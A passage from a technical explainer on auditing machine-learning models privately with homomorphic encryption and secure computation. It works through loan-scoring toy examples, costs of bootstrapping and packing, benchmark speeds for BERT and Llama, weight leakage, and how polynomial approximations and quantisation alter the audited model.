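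Later measurements look very different. Lycklama and colleagues timed a hash-based check of this kind in their own system, Arc. The check took more than thirty hours for a single prediction from an image classifier with 3.9 million parameters, over a simulated long-distance connection. Segal and colleagues had warned that hashing would add relatively more overhead as private inference improved, and this seems to have happened. Newer protocols multiply and add hidden numbers very efficiently, but a hash function consists mostly of other operations.

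Arc replaces the hash with a check that needs only additions and multiplications by public numbers. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the weights are 3, 5 and 2, the polynomial is 3B + 5B² + 2B³, and the provider commits to it. During the audit, the parties pick a random value for B only after the provider has entered its weights into the secure computation. If they pick 10, the original weights give 30 + 500 + 2,000 = 2,530. If the provider has entered 3, 5 and 4 instead, the result is 4,530. The provider must then prove that the polynomial it committed to has the same value at 10. Two different polynomials with 85 million coefficients can agree at no more than 85 million points, and Arc draws B from a range of more than 10^75 numbers, so a provider that has changed a weight has practically no chance of passing. A random number added to the result hides what it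 would otherwise reveal about the weights.

With this method, the checks added between a few seconds and a few minutes to each prediction for models of up to 85 million parameters. They still took at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. However, the servers can reuse the checked weights, so an audit with thousands of inputs should need to check the weights only once.

Arc ties its audits to live use more tightly than the other designs. With every prediction, the customer gets a 720-byte receipt that links it to the model and its training data, and an audit can start only from a valid receipt. Lycklama and colleagues implemented audits of one past prediction at a time, for example to check whether the model would have treated a similar person the same way. Measuring a demographic parity gap over a fresh audit set would need a new audit function. The main obstacle for a provider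 and an auditor who distrust each other is that Arc was measured with three servers, of which at most one may be dishonest. They would have to agree on a third operator, and the privacy of both the inputs and the model would depend on that operator not colluding with anyone. Lycklama and colleagues note that a two-party version would need protocols with more overhead.

PrivaDE works between two parties even if either is malicious, but it fully protects only part of the computation. Wong and colleagues cut the model into three blocks. Only the first, up to the first nonlinear step, runs as a secure computation. The model owner then gives the weights of the middle block to the data owner, who runs it and sends the results back for the final block. Both sides therefore reveal something, and the limits on what they reveal come from experiments. For images, Wong and colleagues accept a cut if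 the best reconstruction they can make from the intermediate results is unrecognisable. This test may be good enough for selling photographs, but it is probably not enough for a hospital's patient records.

The protocol is still slow and transfers a lot of data. For 50 images of handwritten digits and a model with 3,968 parameters, it took 45 seconds after preparation and 13 minutes in total. The small first block alone generated about 400 GB of traffic, in a test where both parties ran on the same machine. With 1.7 million parameters, the total was 56 minutes. Wong and colleagues reached these sizes by training a smaller model to imitate the original, which in one case lowered its accuracy from 37% to 27%. That does little harm when the aim is to estimate a rough price for a dataset, but in an audit it would break the identity guarantee, because the provider would be submitting a different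 model.

TRUCE, a benchmarking platform by Rajore and colleagues, handles much larger models. Its cryptographic mode ran Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, at 12.3 seconds per test item, compared with 0.05 seconds without encryption. The full test of 5,153 items would therefore take about 17.6 hours instead of less than five minutes, and the two machines exchanged roughly 39 GB for each item. This mode doesn't guarantee correctness in the sense an audit needs, because it assumes that both sides are semi-honest. Nothing ties the weights that the model owner enters to a commitment, so the owner could present one model and enter another in the test. Rajore and colleagues do propose a commitment for the test data, because a benchmark's owner could show a good dataset to the people who check its quality and use a poor one in the evaluation.

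## How can a provider run a model on inputs it cannot read?

In the private information retrieval (PIR) example, the provider added up numbers it could not read. Running a model uses the same kind of encryption for a much more complex calculation, in which the provider has to multiply as well as add, often many times in a row.

### A loan score on encrypted inputs

Suppose a bank scores applicants on two features with the formula

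score = 3 × income − 2 × debt − 1

and approves anyone whose score is positive. The provider holds the weights in the clear. The auditor wants to test an applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 3, in some convenient unit, so the right answer is 12 − 6 − 1 = 5.

To encrypt a number, the auditor multiplies it by 100, adds a small random error, and hides the result under a mask, which is a public random number times the secret key. The key is 7 again, but the arithmetic is now modulo 10,000, so only the last four digits are kept.

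| Feature | Value | Public number | Mask | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 2,318 | 2,318 × 7 → 6,226 | 6,226 + 400 + 1 = 6,627 |
| Debt | 3 | 5,904 | 5,904 × 7 → 1,328 | 1,328 + 300 − 2 = 1,626 |

A ciphertext is the pair of public number and masked value. The provider applies its weights to both halves:

- masked values: 3 × 6,627 − 2 × 1,626 − 100 → 6,529
- public numbers: 3 × 2,318 − 2 × 5,904 → 5,146

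The 100 is the formula's constant, scaled up like the other values. The auditor computes the combined mask, 5,146 × 7 → 6,022, and subtracts it from 6,529. That leaves 507, which rounds to 500 and scales back down to a score of 5. The provider has learned neither the features nor the score.

The leftover 7 is noise. The two original errors, 1 and −2, went through the same formula as the features and came out as 3 × 1 − 2 × (−2) = 7. The auditor can round the noise away as long as it stays below 50. With weights of 30 and −20, the noise would have been 70, and the auditor would have read the wrong score.

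A neural network also has to multiply encrypted values by each other, for example to square one. Call the two ciphertexts (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) and the key s. Subtracting the mask from each gives b₁ − a₁s and b₂ − a₂s, and their product is

b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The provider can compute b₁b₂, the bracket and a₁a₂ without knowing s. This leaves it with three numbers instead of two. It converts them back into an ordinary pair using an encrypted copy of s² that the auditor supplies in advance, a step called key switching.

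### Noise, depth and bootstrapping

Multiplying two encrypted values also multiplies their scales, so the product is scaled by 10,000 instead of 100. The provider corrects this by dividing the ciphertext by 100. Without their masks, the income and debt above are 401 and 298. Their product divided by 100 is about 1,195 instead of the exact 1,200. The error has grown to 5, and it would grow further with each multiplication.

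The division after every multiplication also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus by a factor of roughly the scale, as Park, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*. If the modulus starts with 12 digits and the scale takes up two, four multiplications leave four digits, two for the scale and two for the message. A fifth would leave no room for the message.

The important quantity is therefore the multiplicative depth, which is the length of the longest chain of successive multiplications. Additions do not increase it. Computing the eighth power of a number by multiplying in one factor at a time has a depth of seven, while squaring three times gives the same result with a depth of three.

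The provider can't start with an arbitrarily large modulus, because a larger modulus makes the encryption easier to break unless the ciphertext also gets longer. A real ciphertext consists of two polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients each. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for running language models on encrypted text, uses 65,536 coefficients and a 1,743-bit modulus to meet the usual security standard. Unused depth also slows the computation. *EncFormer* (2026) measured the basic operations in two software libraries and found that they take longer as the depth increases.

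Bootstrapping gets around the limit on multiplications. Decryption is a calculation that multiplies the public number by the key, subtracts, and drops the surplus leading digits. If the provider has an encrypted copy of the key, it can perform this calculation under encryption, producing a new ciphertext of the same message with room for more multiplications. In 2009, Craig Gentry first demonstrated encryption that supports unlimited computation, according to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026).

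Dropping the digits is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the provider approximates it with a polynomial, which uses a lot of depth. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) runs a version on graphics processors (GPUs) in which a bootstrap uses 33 levels of the modulus and leaves 18 for useful work. Each bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on one Nvidia B200, a data-centre GPU, and 7.5 milliseconds on eight.

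### Choosing a scheme

The main encryption schemes differ in the kind of number they handle. A tutorial from Seoul National University (2026) sorts them into three families.

| Schemes | Values | What they compute well | Main drawback for a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFV and BGV | Whole numbers modulo a chosen number | Exact sums and products on many values at once | The provider must turn the weights into integers, and results that grow too large wrap around |
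| CKKS | Real or complex numbers, approximately | Sums and products on many values at once | Small errors remain in the answer |
| FHEW and TFHE | Single bits or small integers | Logic and table lookups | Each value holds only a few bits and usually needs its own bootstrap |

BFV works as in the loan example, with the message in the leading digits and rounding to remove the noise. BGV keeps the message in the trailing digits, with much the same result. CKKS leaves out the final rounding, so the auditor in the example would read a score of 5.07. The leftover noise is usually harmless in a network whose weights are rounded anyway, and CKKS lets the provider work with fractions. Nearly all recent systems for large networks use CKKS.

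TFHE combines each bootstrap with a table lookup. The provider can choose any table, so it can apply a function such as "replace negative numbers with zero" exactly, whereas CKKS and BFV need a polynomial. Table lookups also make comparisons like "is income above 40,000?" fairly easy. A decision tree consists of such comparisons, so an auditor who wants to test one would probably do better with TFHE than with CKKS. But one lookup at a time is too slow for the wide layers of a language model, which have hundreds of thousands of values.

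### Packing

A CKKS ciphertext with 65,536 coefficients can hold 32,768 numbers, in positions called slots. Each addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. The provider can't pick out a single slot, but it can rotate the whole row, moving every value by the same number of places.

That is enough for a matrix product. Suppose a layer computes two sums from the loan features, 3 × income − 2 × debt and 1 × income + 4 × debt. The auditor packs the features as (4, 3). The provider then

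1. multiplies them by the weights on the matrix's diagonal, (3, 4), to get (12, 12);
2. rotates the features to (3, 4) and multiplies them by the remaining weights, (−2, 1), to get (−6, 4);
3. adds the two results to get (6, 16).

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies each diagonal of the matrix by its own rotation of the input. Every rotation needs a key switch, and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* attributes more than half of the total running time to rotations. Much of the progress in this field has come from arranging the numbers so that fewer rotations are needed. Zhang and colleagues count 9,648 rotations for all the matrix products in one pass of the language model BERT-Base, compared with 22,224 for an earlier system called THOR.

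The auditor can fill the slots in two ways. If it packs one applicant's features together, it gets that applicant's answer with the lowest latency. If it packs the same feature of thousands of applicants into one ciphertext, throughput is high because the provider needs few or no rotations and processes everyone in a single run, but no answer is ready until the whole batch is finished.

CryptoNets, which Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2016, took the second approach. It gave each pixel position its own ciphertext, whose slots held that pixel from different images. A run on handwritten digits took about four minutes, whether it contained one image or 4,096. In 2019 LoLa, by Alon Brutzkus, Oren Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, packed the pixels of a single image together and changed the arrangement from layer to layer. It classified one digit in about two seconds, with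 the same accuracy of roughly 99%.

This difference matters for interpreting speed claims. Zhang and colleagues report 2.36 minutes per text for BERT-Base on one GPU, but that is an average over a batch of 256. The whole batch takes about ten hours, and a single text takes just as long. The average is the right figure for an audit with a fixed list of 400 applications, but an investigator who wants to read one answer before choosing the next question needs to know the latency.

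### One encrypted pass, layer by layer

*FEnc²* (2026) tests LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Both kinds compute weighted sums, so both amount to matrix products. Between them come three activations, the nonlinear steps, which *FEnc²* replaces with quadratic polynomials. The provider can adjust the neighbouring weights so that each of these is a plain square. An encrypted pass then looks like this:

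| Step | Operation | Matrix products so far | Depth used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First convolution | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Square every value | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Second convolution | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Square every value | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | First fully connected layer | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | Square every value | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | Second fully connected layer | 4 | 7 |

The auditor decrypts ten scores, one for each digit, and takes the highest. A depth of seven fits into the initial modulus, so the provider doesn't have to bootstrap.

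A PIR query stops after the equivalent of step 1. The provider never multiplies two encrypted values, so it can use short ciphertexts and a small modulus, and each multiplication takes much less computation than one in LeNet.

BERT-Base, a language model from 2018 that researchers mostly use to classify short texts, shows how the work multiplies. It has 12 layers, and each splits its attention step, which relates the words of a text to one another, into 12 parallel heads. By the breakdown in *MOAI*, one layer takes

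- 36 products with the provider's weights, three for each head;
- 24 products of two encrypted matrices, two for each head;
- 3 larger products with weights, one after the attention step and two in the rest of the layer.

That makes 63 products per layer and 756 in total. Each layer also needs four rounds of bootstrapping, each of which refreshes many ciphertexts. Jayashankar and colleagues count 997 individual bootstraps for a pass through the model in their own implementation, and 5,890 for Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues measured 141 seconds per text, of which bootstrapping took about 104, matrix products 35 and everything else 2.

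An operation's position in the chain can greatly affect how long it takes. The two products of encrypted matrices in each attention head involve the same number of multiplications, but in *MOAI* the first takes 8.55 seconds per text in total and the second 0.26. The two use different packing, but a large part of the gap must come from the modulus, which is much bigger when the first product runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a fast extra bootstrap in the middle of the attention step, so that the preceding products can run with a smaller modulus.

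### Measured speeds

Recent measurements use a few standard models. ResNet-20 is a small network that sorts images of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes. *NPUFHE* (2026) ran it on an Ascend NPU, a processor built for neural networks. For BERT-Base and Llama-3-8B, the usual input is 128 tokens, or word fragments, which is about a paragraph. *TurboFHE* (Honghui You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the fastest results for those two models, using software that automatically determines how to divide the computation among several GPUs. Park and colleagues timed Llama-2-7B on a longer input in which only the last 128 tokens were secret.

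All the times below are for a single input.

| Model | Measured by | Processor | One processor | Eight processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | *NPUFHE* | Ascend NPU | 9.87 s | – |
| ResNet-20 | Jayashankar and colleagues | B200 | 0.46 s | 0.30 s |
| BERT-Base | Jayashankar and colleagues | B200 | 28.3 s | 8.8 s |
| BERT-Base | You and colleagues | RTX 5090 | 17.8 s | 8.1 s |
| BERT-Base | You and colleagues | H100 | 15.0 s | 4.9 s |
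| Llama-3-8B | Fan and colleagues | H100 | 366 s | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Jayashankar and colleagues | B200 | 241 s | 43 s |
| Llama-3-8B | You and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000 | 85 s | 21.6 s |
| Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens | Park and colleagues | RTX 4090 | – | 85 s |

THOR, published in 2025, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. Honghui You and colleagues ran the same encrypted algorithm on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds, so the gain came entirely from better software. They also timed BERT on the RTX 5090, a consumer card, so an auditor and provider wouldn't necessarily need data-centre hardware.

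Larger image models are slower than ResNet-20. *PRICE* (2026) cites measurements in which a system called NeuJeans took 14 seconds to run ResNet-18 and 56 seconds to run ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ResNet-50 classified 74.1% of 3,000 test images correctly.

The times for the Llama models cover only reading the prompt and producing the first token of the answer. Park and colleagues needed another 33 seconds for each further token. An auditor who can phrase the test so that the first token is the decision, "yes" or "no", avoids most of this extra time, but a model that reasons at length before answering would take hours. Park and colleagues' arrangement would suit many audits, because the instructions to the model are often public and only the applicant's details need hiding.

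Running the same models without encryption is still far faster. Jayashankar and colleagues timed BERT-Base at 5 milliseconds and Llama-3-8B at 20 milliseconds on one B200, which makes the encrypted versions about 5,700 and 12,000 times slower. In *SoK*, a survey of 20 CKKS systems for language models, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) also put the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude and judged the method impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer. The delay matters less for an audit, which does not need an immediate answer. In January 2026, Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues wrote in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that time and memory limited the technique to "severely reduced models and datasets". That now seems too pessimistic given the Llama results, although 8 billion parameters is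 still small for a commercial language model.

### Memory and traffic

Before the provider can multiply its weights by a ciphertext, it must encode the weights as polynomials too, which makes them much larger. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-8B would take up 112 TB once encoded. They reduced this to 982 GB, which fits in the main memory of a large server, by exploiting repetitions in the encoded weights. The same method reduced BERT-Base from 1.5 TB to 16.6 GB. Fan and colleagues encode weights during the computation and reuse the encoded weights across several ciphertexts. Their run of Llama-3-8B needed at most 58.9 GiB of GPU memory.

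The ciphertexts are moderate in size. With the parameters in *Cerium*, the largest has two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,446 bits, for a total of about 24 MB. After the auditor has looked up the tokens in a table, a text for BERT-Base consists of 128 × 768 numbers. The program that Honghui You and colleagues ran packs these into four ciphertexts, so the auditor would upload less than 100 MB. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 numbers per token, the upload should take 16 ciphertexts and less than 400 MB. By comparison, the cryptographic mode of TRUCE exchanged roughly 39 GB per test item for a model of similar size.

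The auditor also has to supply the keys for rotations, multiplications and bootstrapping. Jayashankar and colleagues put the size of these keys at 10 to 50 GB for typical models. That is a lot to upload, but the provider can reuse the keys for the whole audit.

### How faithful the encrypted answers are

In most of these experiments, encryption barely changes accuracy. *NPUFHE* reports 92.21% for the encrypted ResNet-20 and 92.41% for the unencrypted one. Jayashankar and colleagues found no difference for their ResNet-20 (91.4%) or for BERT-Base on a test of textual inference (69.3%).

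Two versions of a model can be equally accurate and still give different answers, however, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the encrypted and ordinary versions of BERT-Base disagreed, and found disagreements on 4 of 1,822 items in one dataset, 27 of 5,464 in a second and 42 of 3,001 in a third. The second rate is about 0.5%, the same share as the two altered answers that were enough to pass the loan audit. Encryption errors should not systematically favour the provider, so they would rarely do as much damage as a deliberate change. But an auditor should expect a few decisions close to the cut-off to flip, and should not draw strong conclusions from a result that misses the tolerance by one or two answers.

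### Measurements and estimates

Some widely quoted speeds don't come from a complete run. The time reported for NEXUS, an early system, is the sum of separate timings for parts of a language model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it omits the time needed to convert data from one packing to the next. The 13,271 seconds that Jayashankar and colleagues give for NEXUS on Llama-3-8B is also extrapolated from 8 tokens to 128.

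Claims about special-purpose chips also need care. Several research groups have designed processors for homomorphic encryption, and Jayashankar and colleagues compare their own GPU times with three of these designs. Eight B200 GPUs were 4.4 times slower than the fastest design, but the chip times were simulated rather than measured on hardware.

### What the returned ciphertext reveals

The loan example also shows how the ciphertext the provider returns can reveal the model's weights. The public half of the answer was 5,146, which the provider computed as 3 × 2,318 − 2 × 5,904. The auditor chose 2,318 and 5,904 itself. If it guesses that the weights are whole numbers between −10 and 10, it can try all 441 pairs, and only 3 and −2 give 5,146. The constant then follows from the score. The auditor can therefore recover the whole model from one answer, although the score alone would give it only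 one equation for three unknowns.

The noise also leaks information about the weights. The auditor knows that its original errors were 1 and −2 and that the error in the result is 7, which gives it another equation for the weights. In a deep network, key switching and bootstrapping make such traces much harder to interpret, but ordinary homomorphic encryption doesn't guarantee that they reveal nothing.

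A protocol has circuit privacy if the recipient can learn nothing about the computation from the returned ciphertext except the answer. Usually, the auditor first gives the provider a stock of encryptions of zero. The provider adds a random selection of them to its result, which leaves the score unchanged but scrambles the public half of the ciphertext. The provider then adds a random error much larger than the existing noise. In the example, the auditor might get 476 instead of 507. The auditor still rounds this to 500, but can no longer tell how much of the difference came from the weights. With numbers this small, the 7 isn't hidden very well. Real systems choose the added error from a range so much wider than the old noise that the sum reveals practically nothing about that noise.

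The provider must keep enough of the modulus free for the extra error. CKKS has no final rounding, so the added error also stays in the score and makes it less precise unless the provider raises the scale. The method also depends on the auditor's ciphertexts having normal noise. A malicious auditor could send malformed ciphertexts whose noise is too large for the added error to mask, so the provider needs some check on what it receives.

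CKKS also creates a risk for the auditor. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that publishing exact decrypted results can expose the key. If the provider learned that its answer decrypted to 507, it could subtract that from 6,529 to get 6,022, then look for a key that turns 5,146 into 6,022. Only two keys, 7 and 5,007, do this. An auditor that shares individual scores should round them or add noise first. Publishing only a pass or fail is much safer.

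The systems in the speed table were built for customers who want to hide their prompts, and the measured times don't include this protection for the weights. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, and Jayashankar and colleagues exclude model stealing from their security goals. Adding circuit privacy at the end of a computation with thousands of bootstraps would probably take little extra time, but a provider can't assume that existing software includes it.

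It would also have to decide what the answer should contain. These systems generally return scores, which reveal more about the model than decisions do. To return only "approve" or "refuse", the provider must compare the score with the cut-off under encryption. TFHE can do this with a simple lookup, but CKKS needs another polynomial and more depth, and may give the wrong decision when a score is very close to the cut-off.

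## What do polynomial approximations and quantisation do to the model being tested?

In the encrypted run of LeNet, the provider replaced the network's activations with quadratic polynomials. Other schemes require the provider to convert the weights to small integers. Either step produces an adapted model, h′, which can make different decisions from the original model, h. If customers get their decisions from h, an honest and perfectly private audit of h′ can still reach the wrong verdict about h.

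### Functions that need more than addition and multiplication

The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. An ordinary program computes it by checking the number's sign, but the provider can't see the sign of an encrypted number. The provider can only add and multiply, so whatever it computes is a polynomial. A polynomial that is zero for every negative number is also zero for every positive number, so no polynomial equals ReLU.

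Other common functions fail for similar reasons:

- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models, settles towards zero for large negative inputs, while every polynomial except a constant grows without limit.
- Softmax, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, needs exponentials and a division.
- Normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, needs a division by a square root.
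- The larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so a maximum is as hard as ReLU. Comparing a loan score with a cut-off is just as hard.

Schemes that calculate modulo a prime p are an exception in theory, because a polynomial can reproduce any function modulo p exactly. But the polynomial's degree may be as high as p − 1, which is far too high for numbers of a useful size.

### A quadratic in place of ReLU

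Suppose the inputs to an activation lie between −4 and 4. The best quadratic replacement for ReLU is then

p(x) = x²/8 + x/2 + 1/4

| x | ReLU(x) | p(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.875 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.25 | 4.25 |

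Inside the interval, the error reaches its maximum size of 0.25 at five points, with alternating signs, and no other quadratic has a smaller maximum error. This is called a minimax approximation, and it is the standard choice for encrypted networks according to Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026), in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*. They also prove that for ReLU the maximum error grows in proportion to the width of the interval, so a quadratic covering −8 to 8 would have double the error, 0.5.

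The error is 0.875 just outside the interval and grows quickly farther out. For an input of −20, the polynomial gives 40.25, while ReLU gives 0. If the following layers passed that value on unchanged, the next two activations would increase it to about 223 and then about 6,300.

A higher degree reduces the error inside the interval but makes the polynomial more extreme outside it. Woo and colleagues fit ReLU between −1 and 1 with a polynomial of degree 14, whose largest error there should be about 0.01. At x = 1.5 it is off by about 4,090. The direction of the error can also change. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) uses

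P(x) = −0.001220703125x⁴ + 0.1181640625x² + 0.5x + 0.40625

between −7 and 7. At x = 12 this gives −1.9, so a strong positive signal comes out negative.

The provider can add a polynomial that roughly clips the inputs, leaving values inside the interval almost unchanged and pushing larger ones back towards the edge. An input of 6 to the quadratic above would be treated as about 4. This limits the error, but it adds depth and only works up to some larger limit. Woo and colleagues then choose the interval that minimises the average squared error over the values they expect. This suits a commercial service, but in an audit the applicants with unusual values would get the largest errors, and they may well belong disproportionately to one group.

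### Degree, depth and retraining

*PAPER* (Chielle, Alam and colleagues, 2025) gives the multiplicative depth of a polynomial of degree d as log₂ d, rounded up, plus one for multiplying by the coefficients. A quadratic therefore has a depth of 2, and a polynomial of degree 4 has a depth of 3. ResNet-20 has 19 activations, so using quadratics instead of degree-4 polynomials saves 19 levels.

To approximate ReLU closely without an enormous polynomial, the provider can apply several small ones in a row. It uses the identity

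ReLU(x) = x × (1 + sign(x)) / 2

where the sign is 1 or −1. One way to approximate the sign is to apply (3x − x³)/2 repeatedly. Starting from 0.1, this gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and, after eight rounds, 0.998. Starting from −0.1 it gives the same numbers with a minus sign. Values very close to zero need many more rounds, which is why CKKS can get close decisions wrong.

MPCNN, an earlier system that Chielle and colleagues use as a baseline, combines polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27 in each activation. The formula from Chielle and colleagues gives these polynomials depths of 5, 5 and 6, or 16 in total. One such activation would use most of the 18 levels that a bootstrap left for useful work in the system of Jayashankar and colleagues. MPCNN therefore bootstraps 18 times for ResNet-20.

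Chielle and colleagues avoid bootstrapping. They use quadratic activations and save further levels by rearranging the model without changing its function. For instance, a network can compute x² + 2x + 3 instead of 3x² + 6x + 9 if the next layer's weights are tripled. This removes the multiplication by the leading coefficient and reduces the activation's depth to 1. Together with more economical use of the modulus, such steps reduce ResNet-20 from 97 levels with degree-4 activations to 20.

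They ran their system and two baselines, MPCNN and AutoFHE, on the same computer without a GPU. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| System for ResNet-20 | Accuracy | Bootstrapping layers | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCNN | 92.59% | 18 | 2,748 s |
| AutoFHE, faster version | 91.96% | 5 | 1,173 s |
| AutoFHE, more accurate version | 92.89% | 11 | 2,147 s |
| Chielle and colleagues, one network | 94.01% | 0 | 314 s |
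| Chielle and colleagues, two networks combined | 95.08% | 0 | 611 s |

Their own unencrypted ReLU network was 94.84% accurate. The systems probably start from separately trained networks, so the differences in accuracy don't come only from the polynomials.

The quadratics work because Chielle and colleagues train the network with them. They fit each quadratic between −2 and 2 and penalise the network whenever an activation's input leaves that range. When the penalty was too weak, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 11–15%, close to guessing. With a suitable penalty, accuracy averaged 1.84 percentage points below that of ReLU over eight combinations of network and dataset, with losses ranging from 0.78 to 4.59 points. PILLAR, which uses degree-4 polynomials, lost 6.54 points on average in their tests.

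Training gives the network new weights. MPCNN keeps the weights of a finished ReLU network and uses multiplicative depth to approximate its activations, while Chielle and colleagues produce a different network that is about as accurate. Their fastest versions also limit the number of distinct weights in each layer. The 95.08% accuracy comes from averaging two newly trained networks and is higher than the original's. That benefits a customer, but it doesn't show an auditor what the original network decides.

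Some designs simplify the activation function and also accept some disclosure. *Pacifo* (2026) approximates ReLU with a quadratic whose largest error is 0.0606, close to the 0.0625 of the best quadratic between −1 and 1. It trains the network to imitate the original and has the client compute most of the ReLUs without encryption. In an audit, the provider would presumably have to give the auditor the layers containing those ReLUs.

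### Softmax and normalisation

Language models also use functions that combine many values at once, such as softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. To compute softmax for Llama-3-8B, Fan and colleagues scale down the scores so that the exponential is easy to approximate, then repeatedly square the resulting shares and rescale them to add up to 1. For example, the scores 1 and 0 give shares of 0.731 and 0.269. Their squares are 0.534 and 0.072, which rescale to 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax of the doubled scores 2 and 0. Each rescaling needs another polynomial to approximate an inverse square root.

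Softmax normally subtracts the largest score first to keep the exponentials small. Finding the maximum under encryption would be slow, so Fan and colleagues use a fixed estimate from sample texts. The softmax outputs are correct as long as no real score exceeds this estimate. They also fit the polynomial for the inverse square root to the range that Llama's inputs usually cover, because the theoretical range would need a higher-degree polynomial. The adapted model therefore depends on the sample texts as well as the weights, and an auditor who sends unusual prompts may test it outside the conditions it was designed for.

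Wide input ranges are a particular problem for CKKS. *ROSETTA* (2026), which combines CKKS with TFHE lookups, computed softmax on wide input ranges with 2 to 5 more bits of precision than systems that use CKKS alone, some of which failed to run. *Power-Softmax* (2024) instead replaces softmax and normalisation with forms that are easier to approximate and trains the language model from scratch, so an auditor would be testing a model with a different architecture.

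### When an input leaves the interval

Developers usually choose each interval by running the network on sample data and recording the smallest and largest values, perhaps adding a margin. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) shows that legitimate inputs can produce values outside these intervals. A single such value can grow from layer to layer until it exceeds the ciphertext's modulus and ruins the answer. The provider can't detect this because the values are encrypted.

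Kern and colleagues set the intervals using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then tested the network on digits from another collection, USPS. Of the unaltered USPS images, 5.18% produced a value outside its interval (an overflow). They then searched for small rotations, shifts and added noise that would cause more overflows, which raised the share to 12.30%. For the larger of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, none of the unaltered test images caused an overflow, but 46.70% did after small alterations. On a subset of the MNIST cases, they confirmed that every overflow also corrupted the encrypted calculation.

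They also tested a small network on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features. The search found only three overflows, about 0.05% of cases. That is reassuring for simple loan models, but overflows might be more common on a test set that differs from the training data as much as USPS differs from MNIST.

An auditor that receives scores might spot an overflow because the number is absurd, but one that receives only decisions could mistake it for an ordinary approval or refusal. If the auditor complains, the provider learns that the input was unusual. A dishonest provider could also fit the intervals to one group's typical values so that the other group's answers are corrupted more often.

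Kern and colleagues remove the problem by calculating the ranges instead of sampling them:

1. A verification program works out limits for the values entering each activation, valid for every permitted input.
2. The designer fits a polynomial to that range and calculates its largest error.
3. The program includes this error when it works out the limits for the next layer.

The proven ranges are wider than the sampled ones, so the polynomials fit less closely. Kern and colleagues make up for this by fitting a separate polynomial to each neuron and by using GELU. Because GELU is smooth, its approximation error falls much faster as the polynomial's degree rises. A second program then calculates how far the polynomial network's output can be from the original network's.

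| Network | Activation | Degree | Sampled output range | Proven largest difference | Accuracy before → after | Encrypted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | ReLU | 27 | −5.3 to 3.6 | 0.75 | 73.31% → 73.24% | 1 s |
| HELOC | GELU | 27 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.0000038 | 72.25% → 72.25% | 1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ReLU | 119 | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 | 98.64% → 98.64% | 39 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | GELU | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.00031 | 98.93% → 98.93% | 39 s |
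| CIFAR-10, larger | ReLU | 247 | −13.3 to 16.4 | 111.40 | 76.30% → 76.31% | 191 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger | GELU | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 | 77.28% → 75.13% | 191 s |

The guarantee is about as strong as an auditor could want for the small GELU networks, but almost useless for the CIFAR-10 networks, where the possible difference is as large as the scores themselves. The CIFAR-10 networks still don't overflow, and the ReLU version kept its accuracy, but nobody has proved that it makes the same decisions as the original. The method doesn't yet cover bootstrapping, so it can't be used on deep networks or language models. A provider whose model uses ReLU would also have to train a GELU version to get the better guarantee, which would again be a different model.

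### One dot product in integers

Quantisation changes a model even if every activation is exact. BFV and BGV work with integers, and TFHE works with very small ones. Two-party protocols typically use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed number of binary places, and drop the extra places after each multiplication. Most zero-knowledge proof systems use arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the provider has to express the model in integers for them too.

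For example, a bank might score loan applicants with the weights 0.74, −0.31 and 0.52. An applicant with the feature values 1.8, 2.6 and 1.0 has an exact score of 1.332 − 0.806 + 0.520 = 1.046. If the bank approves scores of at least 1, this applicant gets the loan.

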